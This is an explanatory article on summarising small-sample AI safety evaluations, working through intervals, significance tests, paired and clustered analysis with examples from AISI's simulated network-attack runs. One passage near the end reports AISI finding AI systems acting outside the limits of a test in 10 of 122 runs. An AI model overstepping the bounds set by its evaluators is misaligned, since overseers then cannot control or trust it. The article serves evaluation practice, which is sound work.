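# Summarising small-sample AI safety evaluations before a release decision

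## What evaluators must summarise, and why the samples are small

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can do dangerous things, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through laboratory work, or whether its safeguards hold. Many evaluations inform a release decision, the choice to release, restrict, delay or withhold the system. The most realistic tests are also the slowest and most expensive, so that decision often rests on ten runs, a few dozen tasks or one human trial. Evaluators must summarise those results without misleading the person who decides.

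A test of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI system that Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows the difficulty. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave the system a simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimated that it would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the system completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. If a release decision were due by the end of the week, it might depend on whether another hundred runs would bring ten successes or sixty, which is hard to tell from ten runs.

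### Who runs the tests and who reads the results

Much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the systems, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Government institutes such as AISI test some systems before release, but their access depends on the developers and on politics. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new systems with AISI before release but has since reversed that request, according to a Telegraph account in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Independent organisations do the rest of the testing. OpenAI has signed agreements giving staff at four of them (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to unreleased systems and internal data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement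 with four firms*.

Most readers of the summary did not run the test. At OpenAI, a system must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the outcome, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains.

These readers can do more than approve or refuse a release, so a summary that reports only "passed" or "failed" is of little help to them. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its system Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, where its rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* sets out the safeguards for Astra's release. The company held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic went further in November and paused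 the general release of new advanced systems, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### The kinds of evidence

The network attack is an agent task, in which the AI system works through many steps with software tools. Evaluators repeat the whole task several times because the same system succeeds on some runs and fails on others. Ten runs is a fairly large number. AISI averages five for its harder capture-the-flag tasks, in which the system must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden string of text.

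Evaluators also use sets of hard questions whose answers a program or an expert can check, and some of these sets are very small. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at AISI, studied how scores change when a system may do more computation before it answers. Their test material included 100 software tasks from one benchmark but only 12 problems of research-level mathematics.

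Human trials instead measure uplift, which is how much better people perform with an AI system's help. Researchers usually assign participants at random to either the AI system or ordinary tools such as internet search, and give both groups the same work. Expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a system by hand, also depends on people's time and yields even fewer results to count. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, notes that red teamers usually try each scenario only once.

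### Why the samples stay small

Cost is the usual explanation for small samples, but the published figures differ widely. AISI's *HiBayES*, which presents a statistical method for evaluation data, reports that solving a single agent task often costs hundreds of dollars in tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. Yet AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average of about $10 per run and a maximum below $60, even with a limit of 50 million tokens. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected prices for software benchmarks from a public leaderboard. One pass over a benchmark cost between $64 and $2,270, depending on the benchmark and the AI system.

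A price of $10 a run hardly explains why evaluators stop at five, but the expense adds up because they repeat those runs for every combination of task, AI system and test conditions. The main experiment of McFadyen and colleagues covered 398 tasks, six AI systems and two sets of rules about feedback, with five runs of each combination. That makes nearly 24,000 runs, but only five observations (scored outcomes) per system on each task under each set of rules. Shi and colleagues propose to save money by stopping a run once a classifier can predict how it will end, which removed 13% to 26% of the steps in their tests. Even if costs fell by a quarter, the budget for ten runs would buy only about thirteen.

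Extra runs also don't increase the number of tasks. An expert has to write each question, establish the right answer and often draft the marking scheme. Two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million, according to a February 2026 post published by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. The post's author adds that AI systems overtake most such benchmarks within months, after which a high score no longer helps to rule out a risk.

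The events that matter most are also rare. If an AI system completes a dangerous task once in fifty attempts on average, ten runs have an 82% chance of containing no successes. An attacker who can easily try again may not be deterred by the other forty-nine failures. Human trials have a similar problem. When one novice in twenty completes a task, a group of 75 people will produce about four successes, so the comparison between groups depends on a handful of individuals.

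The last limit is the release schedule, which is the main subject of the METR post. In the summer of 2025, its author helped run a randomised trial with Active Site, a research organisation. For eight weeks, 153 novices carried out basic laboratory tasks, some with AI systems and some with only the internet. The trial found no significant effect of AI access on success across the core tasks combined. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. The author writes that AI companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release. Developers launched four new frontier systems while the trial was under way.

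The author proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, rather than making every release wait for one. The results would show how far to trust the quick tests in between. This only works where a company can partly undo a release, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a system it runs on its own servers, which is no longer possible once anyone can download the system. These are one person's conclusions, and he is arguing for more trials of the kind he helped to run, but the mismatch between eight weeks and a few days does not depend on his preferences.

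AISI had earlier tried to fit its testing into the same window by working in tiers. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. A worrying result led to closer manual work, and only the most serious cases led to studies lasting several weeks, including human trials. AISI also wrote its methods and draft reports before it received the system, to leave less work to do under pressure. Schedules may now be loosening. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its new safety requirements slow the pace of its releases, though it did not say by how much.

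### The statistical vocabulary

For the network attack, the *observed rate* is three successes in ten runs, or 30%. The *true rate* is the share of successes that an endless series of runs under the same conditions would approach, and it can't be observed directly. *Sampling error* is the difference between the two due to chance. If the true rate were exactly 30%, ten runs would yield exactly three successes only 27% of the time. They would yield one or none about 15% of the time, and five or more about as often. Typical sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

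A *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range. For three successes in ten, a standard method gives a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 65%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole study many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Readers very often take the 95% as the probability that the true rate lies between 7% and 65%, but that is a different claim and needs a further assumption.

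*Statistical significance* comes in when evaluators compare two results. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best system on the network attack, also had ten attempts and never completed it. Three against zero looks like a clear advance. But suppose that the two systems were equally able and that chance alone dealt the three successes out among the twenty runs. All three would fall to the same system 21% of the time. That figure is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if no real difference existed, and researchers by convention call a result significant when it falls below 5%. This one does not qualify. (The two systems also differed in how far they got, 22 steps on average against 16, and a count of complete attacks throws that information away.)

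The test does not show that the two systems are equally good, because it had little *power*, the probability that a study will give a significant result when a difference of a stated size really exists. Suppose Opus 4.6 could never finish the attack and Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 30%. With ten runs each, Mythos Preview would need at least five successes for a significant result, which would happen only about 15% of the time. Twenty runs each would raise the power to about 76%. Detecting smaller differences takes far more runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), an experiment with AI coding agents on a single task, estimated that it takes about 21 runs of each agent to detect an upgrade of the underlying AI system, and roughly 39 to 113 to tell apart agents that use the same one.

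The remaining terms belong to Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of the unknown rate. It starts from the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the true rate. Calculating the likelihood requires a statistical model, a set of assumptions and equations about how the results arise. The simplest model assumes that the runs are independent and all have the same chance of success. Under that model, the probability of three successes in ten runs is 0.27 if the true rate is 30% and 0.06 if it is 10%. The data therefore favour 30% over 10% by a factor of between four and five.

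A *prior* is a probability distribution for the true rate before the new data, and a *posterior* is the distribution after the data. The analyst calculates the posterior by multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the product to add up to one. If the analyst starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable, three successes in ten runs give a posterior that averages 33%. Its 95% *credible interval*, a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, runs from 11% to 61%. An analyst who accepts the prior can say that the true rate lies in this range with 95% probability. With only ten runs, the prior has a good deal of influence. If the analyst had expected a rate of about 10% and given that expectation the weight of ten earlier runs, the same data would give an average of 20%.

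### What happened, what would happen again, and what happens after release

All of these calculations concern what would happen if evaluators repeated the test. The observed result, that the system completed the attack in three of ten runs, needs no interval because only a scoring error could change it. Both the calculations and the observed result can be correct without settling what the system will do once people can use it. Summaries go wrong when evaluators use a number that addresses one of these three questions to answer another.

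An evaluation can be repeated with the same questions or with new ones. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions that the benchmark samples. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) explains that the second kind needs wider confidence intervals, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. A difference between two AI systems can therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not across the wider population. An evaluator who uses 12 problems to estimate general mathematical ability needs the wider interval.

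Predicting what a model could do after release is harder, because the conditions change. AISI's simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the AI system was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, so AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. The test may also have understated what an attacker could do, because each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, performance was still rising at that limit, and an attacker with more money could go past it. A thousand runs of the same test would estimate the success rate on this undefended network, at this token limit, to within about three percentage points, but they would not measure the rate on a defended network or at a higher limit.

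## Reporting a success rate from a few trials

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten runs. At least four common formulas can put an interval around that 30%, and with so few runs the choice of formula matters. Here *n* is the number of runs, *s* the number of successes, *r* = *s*/*n* the observed rate and *θ* the unknown true rate. The formulas all assume that the runs are independent, share one true rate and were scored correctly.

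### Four intervals for one result

The textbook formula, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is

*r* ± *z* √( *r*(1 − *r*) / *n* )

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The square root is the *standard error*, the typical size of the sampling error, and here it comes to about 14 percentage points. The interval for three successes in ten therefore runs from 2% to 58%. The formula rests on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent observations varies from sample to sample in roughly the bell-shaped pattern of the normal distribution. Ten observations are not many, and the formula also has to estimate the standard error from the same ten runs. The trouble shows at the lower end. A true rate of 5% lies inside the Wald interval, yet an AI system with that rate would manage three or more successes in ten runs only about 1% of the time.

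Edwin Wilson's score interval of 1927 avoids this by calculating a new standard error for every candidate value of *θ*. It includes each candidate for which the observed rate lies within *z* of those standard errors, that is, for which |*r* − *θ*| ≤ *z* √( *θ*(1 − *θ*) / *n* ). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in *θ*, and its two solutions are the limits:

[ *r* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

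For three successes in ten trials, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%. Its centre is 36% because the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%, and its limits always stay between 0% and 100%.

Wilson's method still uses the normal curve as an approximation. The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses the binomial probabilities themselves. Its limits are the solutions of two equations:

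P(*s* or more successes, if *θ* = lower limit) = 0.025

P(*s* or fewer successes, if *θ* = upper limit) = 0.025

For three successes in ten trials, the exact limits are 7% and 65%, the interval quoted earlier. Whatever the true rate, the exact method gives an interval that contains it in at least 95% of repeated studies. The percentage is usually higher because the number of successes must be a whole number, and the intervals are wider as a result.

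The Bayesian alternative starts from the prior used earlier, in which all rates are equally probable (the *uniform* prior). The posterior is then a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown proportions:

*θ* given the data ~ Beta( 1 + *s*, 1 + *n* − *s* )

Three successes and seven failures give Beta(4, 8), whose middle 95% is the credible interval of 11% to 61% given earlier. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova give all of these formulas and point out that the exact limits, like the credible limits, are percentiles of beta distributions, and that adding the uniform prior pulls them inwards.

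| Successes in ten runs | Wald | Wilson | Exact | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |

### When no run succeeds

Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, so *r* is 0, the Wald standard error is √(0 × 1 / 10) = 0, and the interval is a single point at 0%. A system with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time, but the interval, taken literally, rules out any rate above 0%. With one or two successes in ten, the lower limit of the Wald interval is negative, which is impossible for a success rate.

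Bowyer and colleagues calculated intervals from real results for several AI systems on a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15. Some of the Wald intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

After a run of failures an evaluator mostly wants to know how high the true rate could still be. A one-sided bound answers that by placing the whole 5% chance of error on one side. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *θ*)ⁿ, so the exact 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance equals 5%:

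(1 − *θ*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *θ* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all ten runs fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%, so the result is compatible with a system that succeeds one time in four. The table's figure of 31% is higher because it comes from a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves only 2.5% for the upper tail.

For larger samples, a simpler formula is accurate enough. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *θ* the logarithm of 1 − *θ* is close to −*θ*, so the equation reduces to *θ* ≈ 3/*n*, the *rule of three*. With ten runs it gives 30%, which is somewhat too high. With 50 it gives 6% against an exact 5.8%, and with 100 it gives 3% against 2.95%. To put an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, an evaluator needs about 300 runs without a single success. The bound applies only to further runs of the same test.

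### Which intervals deliver their 95%

The Wald formula became common advice for AI evaluations because the best-known benchmarks were large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied methods from experimental design to a field that often reported scores without error bars, and recommended standard errors based on the central limit theorem. Bowyer and colleagues agree that this works with thousands of questions, but object to its use for newer, specialised tests with tens or hundreds.

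Bowyer and colleagues tested the formulas on simulated data. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each interval contained the true rate, which is called its *coverage*. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated level at every size. The researchers decline to name a sample size at which the Wald interval becomes safe, and argue that nobody needs one because the alternatives are as easy to calculate and perform no worse on large samples.

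However, the design favours the Bayesian interval. The true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian analysis used as its prior, and when the two match, a credible interval is mathematically guaranteed to have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried true rates that were mostly high or mostly low, and report that the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as Wald intervals. These results don't show how the Bayesian interval behaves at one particular rate, such as the 2% that might matter for a dangerous task.

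Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested that directly. The September paper presents evalstats, a free software package that chooses statistical methods for small evaluations on the basis of simulations. For pass-or-fail results, Arawjo set the true pass rate to each of twelve values from 2% to 98% and simulated 2,000 datasets for every combination of rate and sample size. He also drew small random subsets from real benchmark results and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the true score.

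| Nominal 95% interval for one success rate | Average coverage | Coverage with 15 items | Worst single condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 83% | 69% | 17% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 83% | 69% | 17% |
| Uniform prior | 95% | 97% | 81% |
| Wilson | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| Exact | 98% | 99% | 95% |

Simple arithmetic explains the worst cases. At a true rate of 2%, ten items will usually produce no successes, and the Wald interval then has zero width and misses the true rate. The uniform-prior interval contains the true rate when there are no successes, but a single success in ten raises its lower limit to 2.3%, which is just too high. Wilson's lower limit in the same case is 1.8%, so its interval still contains the true rate. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval with a different prior, did about equally well, and Arawjo chose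 Wilson over it mainly to keep the package's methods consistent.

The Wilson interval is a sensible default for describing a result. For a claim that a dangerous success rate is below some threshold, the exact interval is easier to justify, even though it is wider. It was the only interval in the table whose coverage never fell below 95%, and the others fell short at low success rates, which are the rates such a claim concerns.

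Arawjo also warns against bootstrap intervals, which many researchers regard as a safe choice because they make few assumptions. The bootstrap imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the spread of the resampled averages as the uncertainty. Resampling can't produce an outcome that the original sample lacks, so ten failures yield thousands of imitation samples with ten failures each. Bowyer and colleagues also found poor coverage. In Arawjo's simulations one variant that adds random noise, the smooth bootstrap, did reach 95% for scores on a continuous or five-point scale, but it became too wide as samples grew. He advises against bootstrap intervals of any kind below 100 items. For a single average on such scales he recommends a t-interval, a relative of the Wald interval for small samples, calculated on the logit scale. (The logit of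 a proportion *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and using it keeps the limits within the range of possible scores.)

The package prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes this floor as loosely informed by the simulations, where limiting false positives without sacrificing power was hardest at 15 items. AISI's ten runs fall below the floor, but an interval for them is still meaningful, because the guarantee behind the exact interval holds for any number of independent runs, and Arawjo's own advice to use Wilson starts at ten observations. Printing nothing may even do harm if it leaves the reader with a bare "30%". The floor makes more sense as a warning about comparisons between AI systems, for which ten observations each provide very little evidence.

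### Three successes against six

In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the AI system Mythos Preview completed the network attack in six of ten runs, twice as many as before.

Fisher's exact test, used earlier to compare three successes with none, also applies here. The two versions had nine successes in twenty runs altogether. If both were equally likely to succeed, the older version would get three or fewer of those nine 18.5% of the time. A gap at least as large in the other direction is just as probable, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37. This is far above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the improvement is not statistically significant.

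A Bayesian analysis of the same counts gives a quite different impression. With uniform priors, the posterior is Beta(4, 8) for the older version and Beta(7, 5) for the newer one. If an analyst draws a value from each distribution many thousands of times, the newer version has the higher rate in 90% of the draws.

Both figures are correct, because they are probabilities of different things. The p-value is calculated by assuming that there is no real difference, so it can't be the probability that the versions are equally good, and it doesn't measure how large an improvement might be. The 90% is the probability that the newer version's rate is higher by any margin, for someone who accepts the priors.

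Patricia Altham showed in 1969 how the two figures are related, as Bowyer and colleagues explain. A one-sided Fisher test gives the same answer as a Bayesian analysis whose priors lean against the difference being tested. Here, those priors treat the older version as if it already had one success and the newer version as if it already had one failure. They give the newer version an 82% chance of being better, which is 100% minus the one-sided p-value of 18.5%. Uniform priors raise that chance to 90%. The two-sided p-value is 0.37 because it also counts differences in the opposite direction.

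A decision maker would also want to know the test's power, which the p-value leaves out, and how uncertain the size of the change is, which the 90% leaves out. The power was again low. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the Fisher test would find a significant difference only about 12% of the time, and the evaluators would need nearly fifty runs of each version to raise that to 80%. The size of the change is also very uncertain. Under the same priors, the 95% credible interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points worse to 60 points better.

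Uniform priors also treat the two versions as unrelated systems about which nothing is known. An analyst who expected successive checkpoints to perform alike would move the two estimates closer together, while one who expected later checkpoints to improve would put the probability above 90%. Neither calculation uses the rest of AISI's evidence. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, which no system had finished before, in three of ten runs. A fair summary would give the counts, the interval for the difference, and the 90% probability with its prior, and would not rest on whether the difference was "significant".

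### Comparing two AI systems on the same items

The runs of the two checkpoints are not naturally paired, because run four of the older checkpoint has nothing in common with run four of the newer one beyond the task itself. When two AI systems attempt the same set of different tasks or questions, their results can be paired by item, and an analysis that uses the pairs can be much more precise.

Suppose that systems A and B attempt the same 40 tasks. Both solve 17, both fail 15, A alone solves seven, and B alone solves one, so A solves 24 in total and B solves 18. Treating these results as separate samples gives a Fisher p-value of 0.26 for the gap of 15 percentage points. But the 32 tasks on which the systems agree can't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other eight. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test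 calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as seven to one under that assumption. The mid-p version, which Arawjo recommends, counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives a p-value of 0.04.

The formulas show where the precision comes from. If *b* is the share of items that only A solves and *c* the share that only B solves, the estimated difference is *b* − *c*, and its standard error is

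√( [ *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ] / *n* )

In the example this is 6.7 percentage points, compared with 11.0 for separate samples. Without pairing, an evaluator would need more than twice as many tasks to get the same precision. The gain depends on the same tasks being hard for both systems. If each system tended to succeed where the other failed, the paired interval would be wider, but it would still be the correct one to report.

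For small samples the standard error alone is again a poor guide, and the two simulation studies partly disagree about what to use instead. Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short of its stated coverage on small paired samples, and recommended their own Bayesian method, which models the correlation between the two systems. Arawjo tested a wider range of methods on 300 simulated datasets for each combination of conditions, including very lopsided cases, such as one system winning nearly every disagreement. He preferred a simple adjustment that Douglas Bonett and Robert Price published in 2012, which adds one imaginary item to each kind of disagreement before applying the usual formula. Its coverage averaged 98% and never fell below 90%. In the 40-task example it gives an interval from just above zero to 28 percentage points.

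The paired method of Bowyer and colleagues came close, with average coverage of 97% and a low of 89%, and at 15 to 30 items the difference is small. However, its coverage fell from 98.6% with 15 items to 95.7% with 100, and Arawjo reports that it deteriorates beyond about 125, although the method was supposed to be useful for up to a few hundred. The cause is probably the way the method samples. It draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data. With more data, fewer candidates have any appreciable weight, so the posterior depends on only a handful of draws. If so, a better sampling algorithm should fix the problem without changing the Bayesian reasoning.

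Bootstrap intervals did worst on paired pass-or-fail data. On synthetic data that Arawjo deliberately made difficult, the ordinary bootstrap covered the true difference 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100, and none of the variants reached 95%. On subsets of real benchmarks, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage rose from 83% with 15 items to just over 95% with 100, so it fell short only on the smaller samples.

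Readers can rarely do a paired analysis because published reports usually give only one percentage for each system. In the example above, a reader told only "60% against 45% on 40 tasks" can calculate the unpaired p-value of 0.26. If the evaluator also reports that A alone solved seven tasks and B alone solved one, readers can calculate the more informative paired p-value.

### Many comparisons

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI system, completed the network attack in three of ten runs in AISI's May report. (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives two of ten, from an earlier report.) With the zero for Opus 4.6 and the two results for Mythos Preview, there are four sets of ten runs and six possible comparisons between them. Each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of a false positive, so if the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one false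 positive could reach 26%. Comparisons that share a system are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. The largest gap among the four models is between Opus 4.6, with no successes, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, with six. Its Fisher p-value is 0.011. Multiplying by the number of comparisons, which is also six, gives 0.065, so the difference is no longer significant. If the evaluators had planned that one comparison before they saw any results, they could have reported 0.011 without correction. A reader therefore can't judge a p-value without knowing how many comparisons the evaluators made and which ones they planned in advance.

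Confidence intervals need a similar adjustment if they are all to be right at once. Šidák's method, which Arawjo recommends below 100 items, raises the level of each interval to the *m*-th root of 95%, where *m* is the number of comparisons. For six comparisons, each interval becomes a 99.1% interval. In the simulations, the Šidák intervals contained all of the true differences at least 95% of the time on average for every type of data and sample size, and 90% of the time in the worst condition. For p-values, Arawjo recommends less conservative methods than Bonferroni's. With 30 or more items, he prefers the Romano-Wolf procedure, which uses resampling to account for the overlap between comparisons. With fewer items, or when any system has fewer than five observations of its rarer outcome, he recommends Shaffer's procedure, which relies on the fact that some combinations of differences are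 logically impossible.

One of Arawjo's demonstrations shows how hard this caution can make it to detect real differences. A small AI system had sorted 120 customer-support messages with each of eight prompts, and he repeatedly drew 20 of the messages at random to imitate a small test. Choosing the prompt with the highest score would have led to an inferior prompt 43% of the time. With bootstrap intervals, even after the Šidák correction, at least one of the 28 comparisons between prompts missed the true difference in about 90% of the draws. With Bonett and Price's intervals this happened in only 0.6%, far below the 5% that the method allows, but those intervals ruled out even the worst prompt in just 3% of the draws. With 80 messages they ruled it out in 97%. A corrected analysis of 20 items will rarely identify a best system, and the practical remedy is to collect more items or compare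 fewer systems.

### A percentage and its denominator

All of these calculations require the counts, which public summaries often omit. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. It mentions 95 tasks over four levels of difficulty, but not how many were expert-level or how often each system attempted them. The smallest denominator that fits all four percentages is 105, which could mean 21 tasks with five attempts each. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview would then be three successes out of 105, but this is a guess that readers should not have to make. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* quotes an earlier AISI figure of 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. Without the counts, outside readers cannot tell whether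 the difference between 73% and 68.6% is due to different tasks, different conditions or chance.

Even when the gap between two success rates is larger, the same percentages could be weak or strong evidence of a difference, depending on the number of runs. Suppose a summary gives a success rate of 29.2% for one AI system and 6.3% for another, without the number of runs. The smallest counts that produce these percentages are 7 of 24 runs and 1 of 16, which would give a Fisher p-value of 0.11. If each system had 48 runs instead, the same percentages would come from 14 and 3 successes, and the p-value would be 0.006.

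AISI published fuller counts in August 2026, when it reported on 122 test runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. It found 19 cases in which an AI system had acted outside the limits of the test. These occurred in 10 of the runs and came mostly from one sustained line of activity. The share of runs with any such action was therefore 8%, not the 16% that dividing 19 by 122 would give. AISI attributed two of the cases to a single GPT-5.6 Sol run. From one run in 35, a reader can calculate a rate of 3% for that system, with an exact interval from 0.1% to 15%.

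## Repeated runs, shared tasks and imperfect graders

AISI's network attack was a single task, so its ten runs could reasonably count as ten independent attempts at the same thing. Most evaluations spread their runs over several tasks, and an evaluator learns much less from a hundred runs on ten tasks than from one run on each of a hundred tasks. If a system has solved a task five times out of five, it will probably solve it again, so the evaluator learns little from a sixth run about the system's ability on other tasks.

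### How much a repeated run adds

The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike the runs of one task are. It is the share of the total variance in results that comes from differences between tasks, and the rest comes from the system's inconsistency on the same task. The usual symbol is *r*, which from here on stands for this correlation and no longer for the observed rate. If an evaluator has *n* results in total, with *m* runs of each task, the *effective sample size* is

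*n* / ( 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* )

With ten tasks, ten runs per task and *r* = 0.5, the hundred results are equivalent to 100 / 5.5, or about 18, independent results. They would be equivalent to 100 if *r* were 0, and to only 10 if *r* were 1, meaning that all runs of a given task had the same result.

The formula follows from the variance of the average score over *k* tasks:

variance = (between-task variance) / *k* + (within-task variance) / (*k* × *m*)

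Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term. With ten tasks and *r* = 0.5, even an unlimited number of runs would be equivalent to at most 20 independent results. Spreading the same hundred runs over 50 tasks, with two runs each, would be equivalent to 67.

An *r* of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran several AI systems up to 64 times per question on two benchmarks. On GAIA, whose questions require tools and several steps of work, *r* ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which require the system to combine several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. They recommend *r* as a measure of consistency, for which a high value is good, but for an evaluator who wants an overall success rate, a high value means that repeated runs of the same task add little information. They calculate that 100 tasks with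 four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Their example assumes an *r* of about 0.83, higher than any they measured, but at 0.5 the reduction is still 65%. Yet they also recommend a standard error that treats all runs as independent. With ten runs per task and *r* = 0.5, that standard error is less than half the correct value.

All of this assumes that the evaluator wants to generalise to new tasks. NIST's distinction between a fixed set of questions and the wider population applies here too. Suppose the system succeeds in half of the hundred runs. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 5 percentage points. The correct figure is 11.7 points for new tasks of the same kind, but only 3.5 for further runs of the same ten tasks, because the differences between those tasks no longer add random variation.

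*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that bootstrapping over individual runs greatly understates the uncertainty because it ignores how much the tasks differ. The *cluster bootstrap* resamples tasks and keeps all the runs of each task it draws. The *hierarchical bootstrap* also resamples the runs within each task, which makes it more cautious, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). Neither method can compensate for having too few tasks.

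### Three tasks, ten runs each

Suppose an evaluator runs a new system ten times on each of three tasks and counts two successes on task A, four on task B and six on task C. The evaluator can estimate the success rates in three ways. Separate estimation bases each task's rate only on that task's runs. Complete pooling assumes that all three tasks share one rate and estimates it from all 30 runs. Partial pooling moves each task's estimate partway towards a common value.

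The common value used for partial pooling here comes from earlier AI systems. The evaluator summarises their results on similar tasks as a Beta(4, 6) prior, which has the weight of ten earlier runs with four successes. The estimate for a task with *s* successes is therefore (4 + *s*) / 20.

| Task | Successes | Separate | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 20% (3% to 56%) | 40% (23% to 59%) | 30% (13% to 51%) |
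| B | 4 of 10 | 40% (12% to 74%) | 40% (23% to 59%) | 40% (20% to 62%) |
| C | 6 of 10 | 60% (26% to 88%) | 40% (23% to 59%) | 50% (29% to 71%) |

The ranges are exact 95% confidence intervals for the separate and completely pooled estimates and 95% credible intervals for the partially pooled ones.

A cluster bootstrap would do badly on these data. It draws three tasks with replacement, and one resample in 27 contains only task A. Its 95% interval for the average rate therefore runs from 20% to 60%, the lowest and highest rates observed. It could never extend beyond them, however different a fourth task might be. If all three tasks had produced four successes, the interval would have had zero width.

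Partial pooling helps when the tasks are alike. Each separate estimate rests on ten runs, so it has a large sampling error. The prior halves that error but biases the estimate somewhat towards 40%. Over repeated tests, this lowers the average squared error for any task whose true rate lies between about 19% and 66%, and raises it outside that range. The prior has less effect when there are more data. With 60 successes in 100 runs, the estimate for task C would be 58%.

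Now suppose that the system completes task C in nine of ten runs, and that task C is the dangerous one. The partially pooled estimate is 65%, and the posterior probability that the true rate is 90% or higher is only 0.2%, although the evaluator observed a rate of 90%. This happens because the prior is based on the assumption that the new system resembles the old ones, and evaluators test new systems largely because they may not. Complete pooling would be worse, since it would give an estimate of 50% for every task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) similarly warns about averages in general, and cites a benchmark on which no AI system was best in every scenario even though some led the overall ranking. An evaluator who pools results should print the raw count for each task next to the pooled estimate. If success on one task would be enough to restrict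 a release, that task needs its own analysis.

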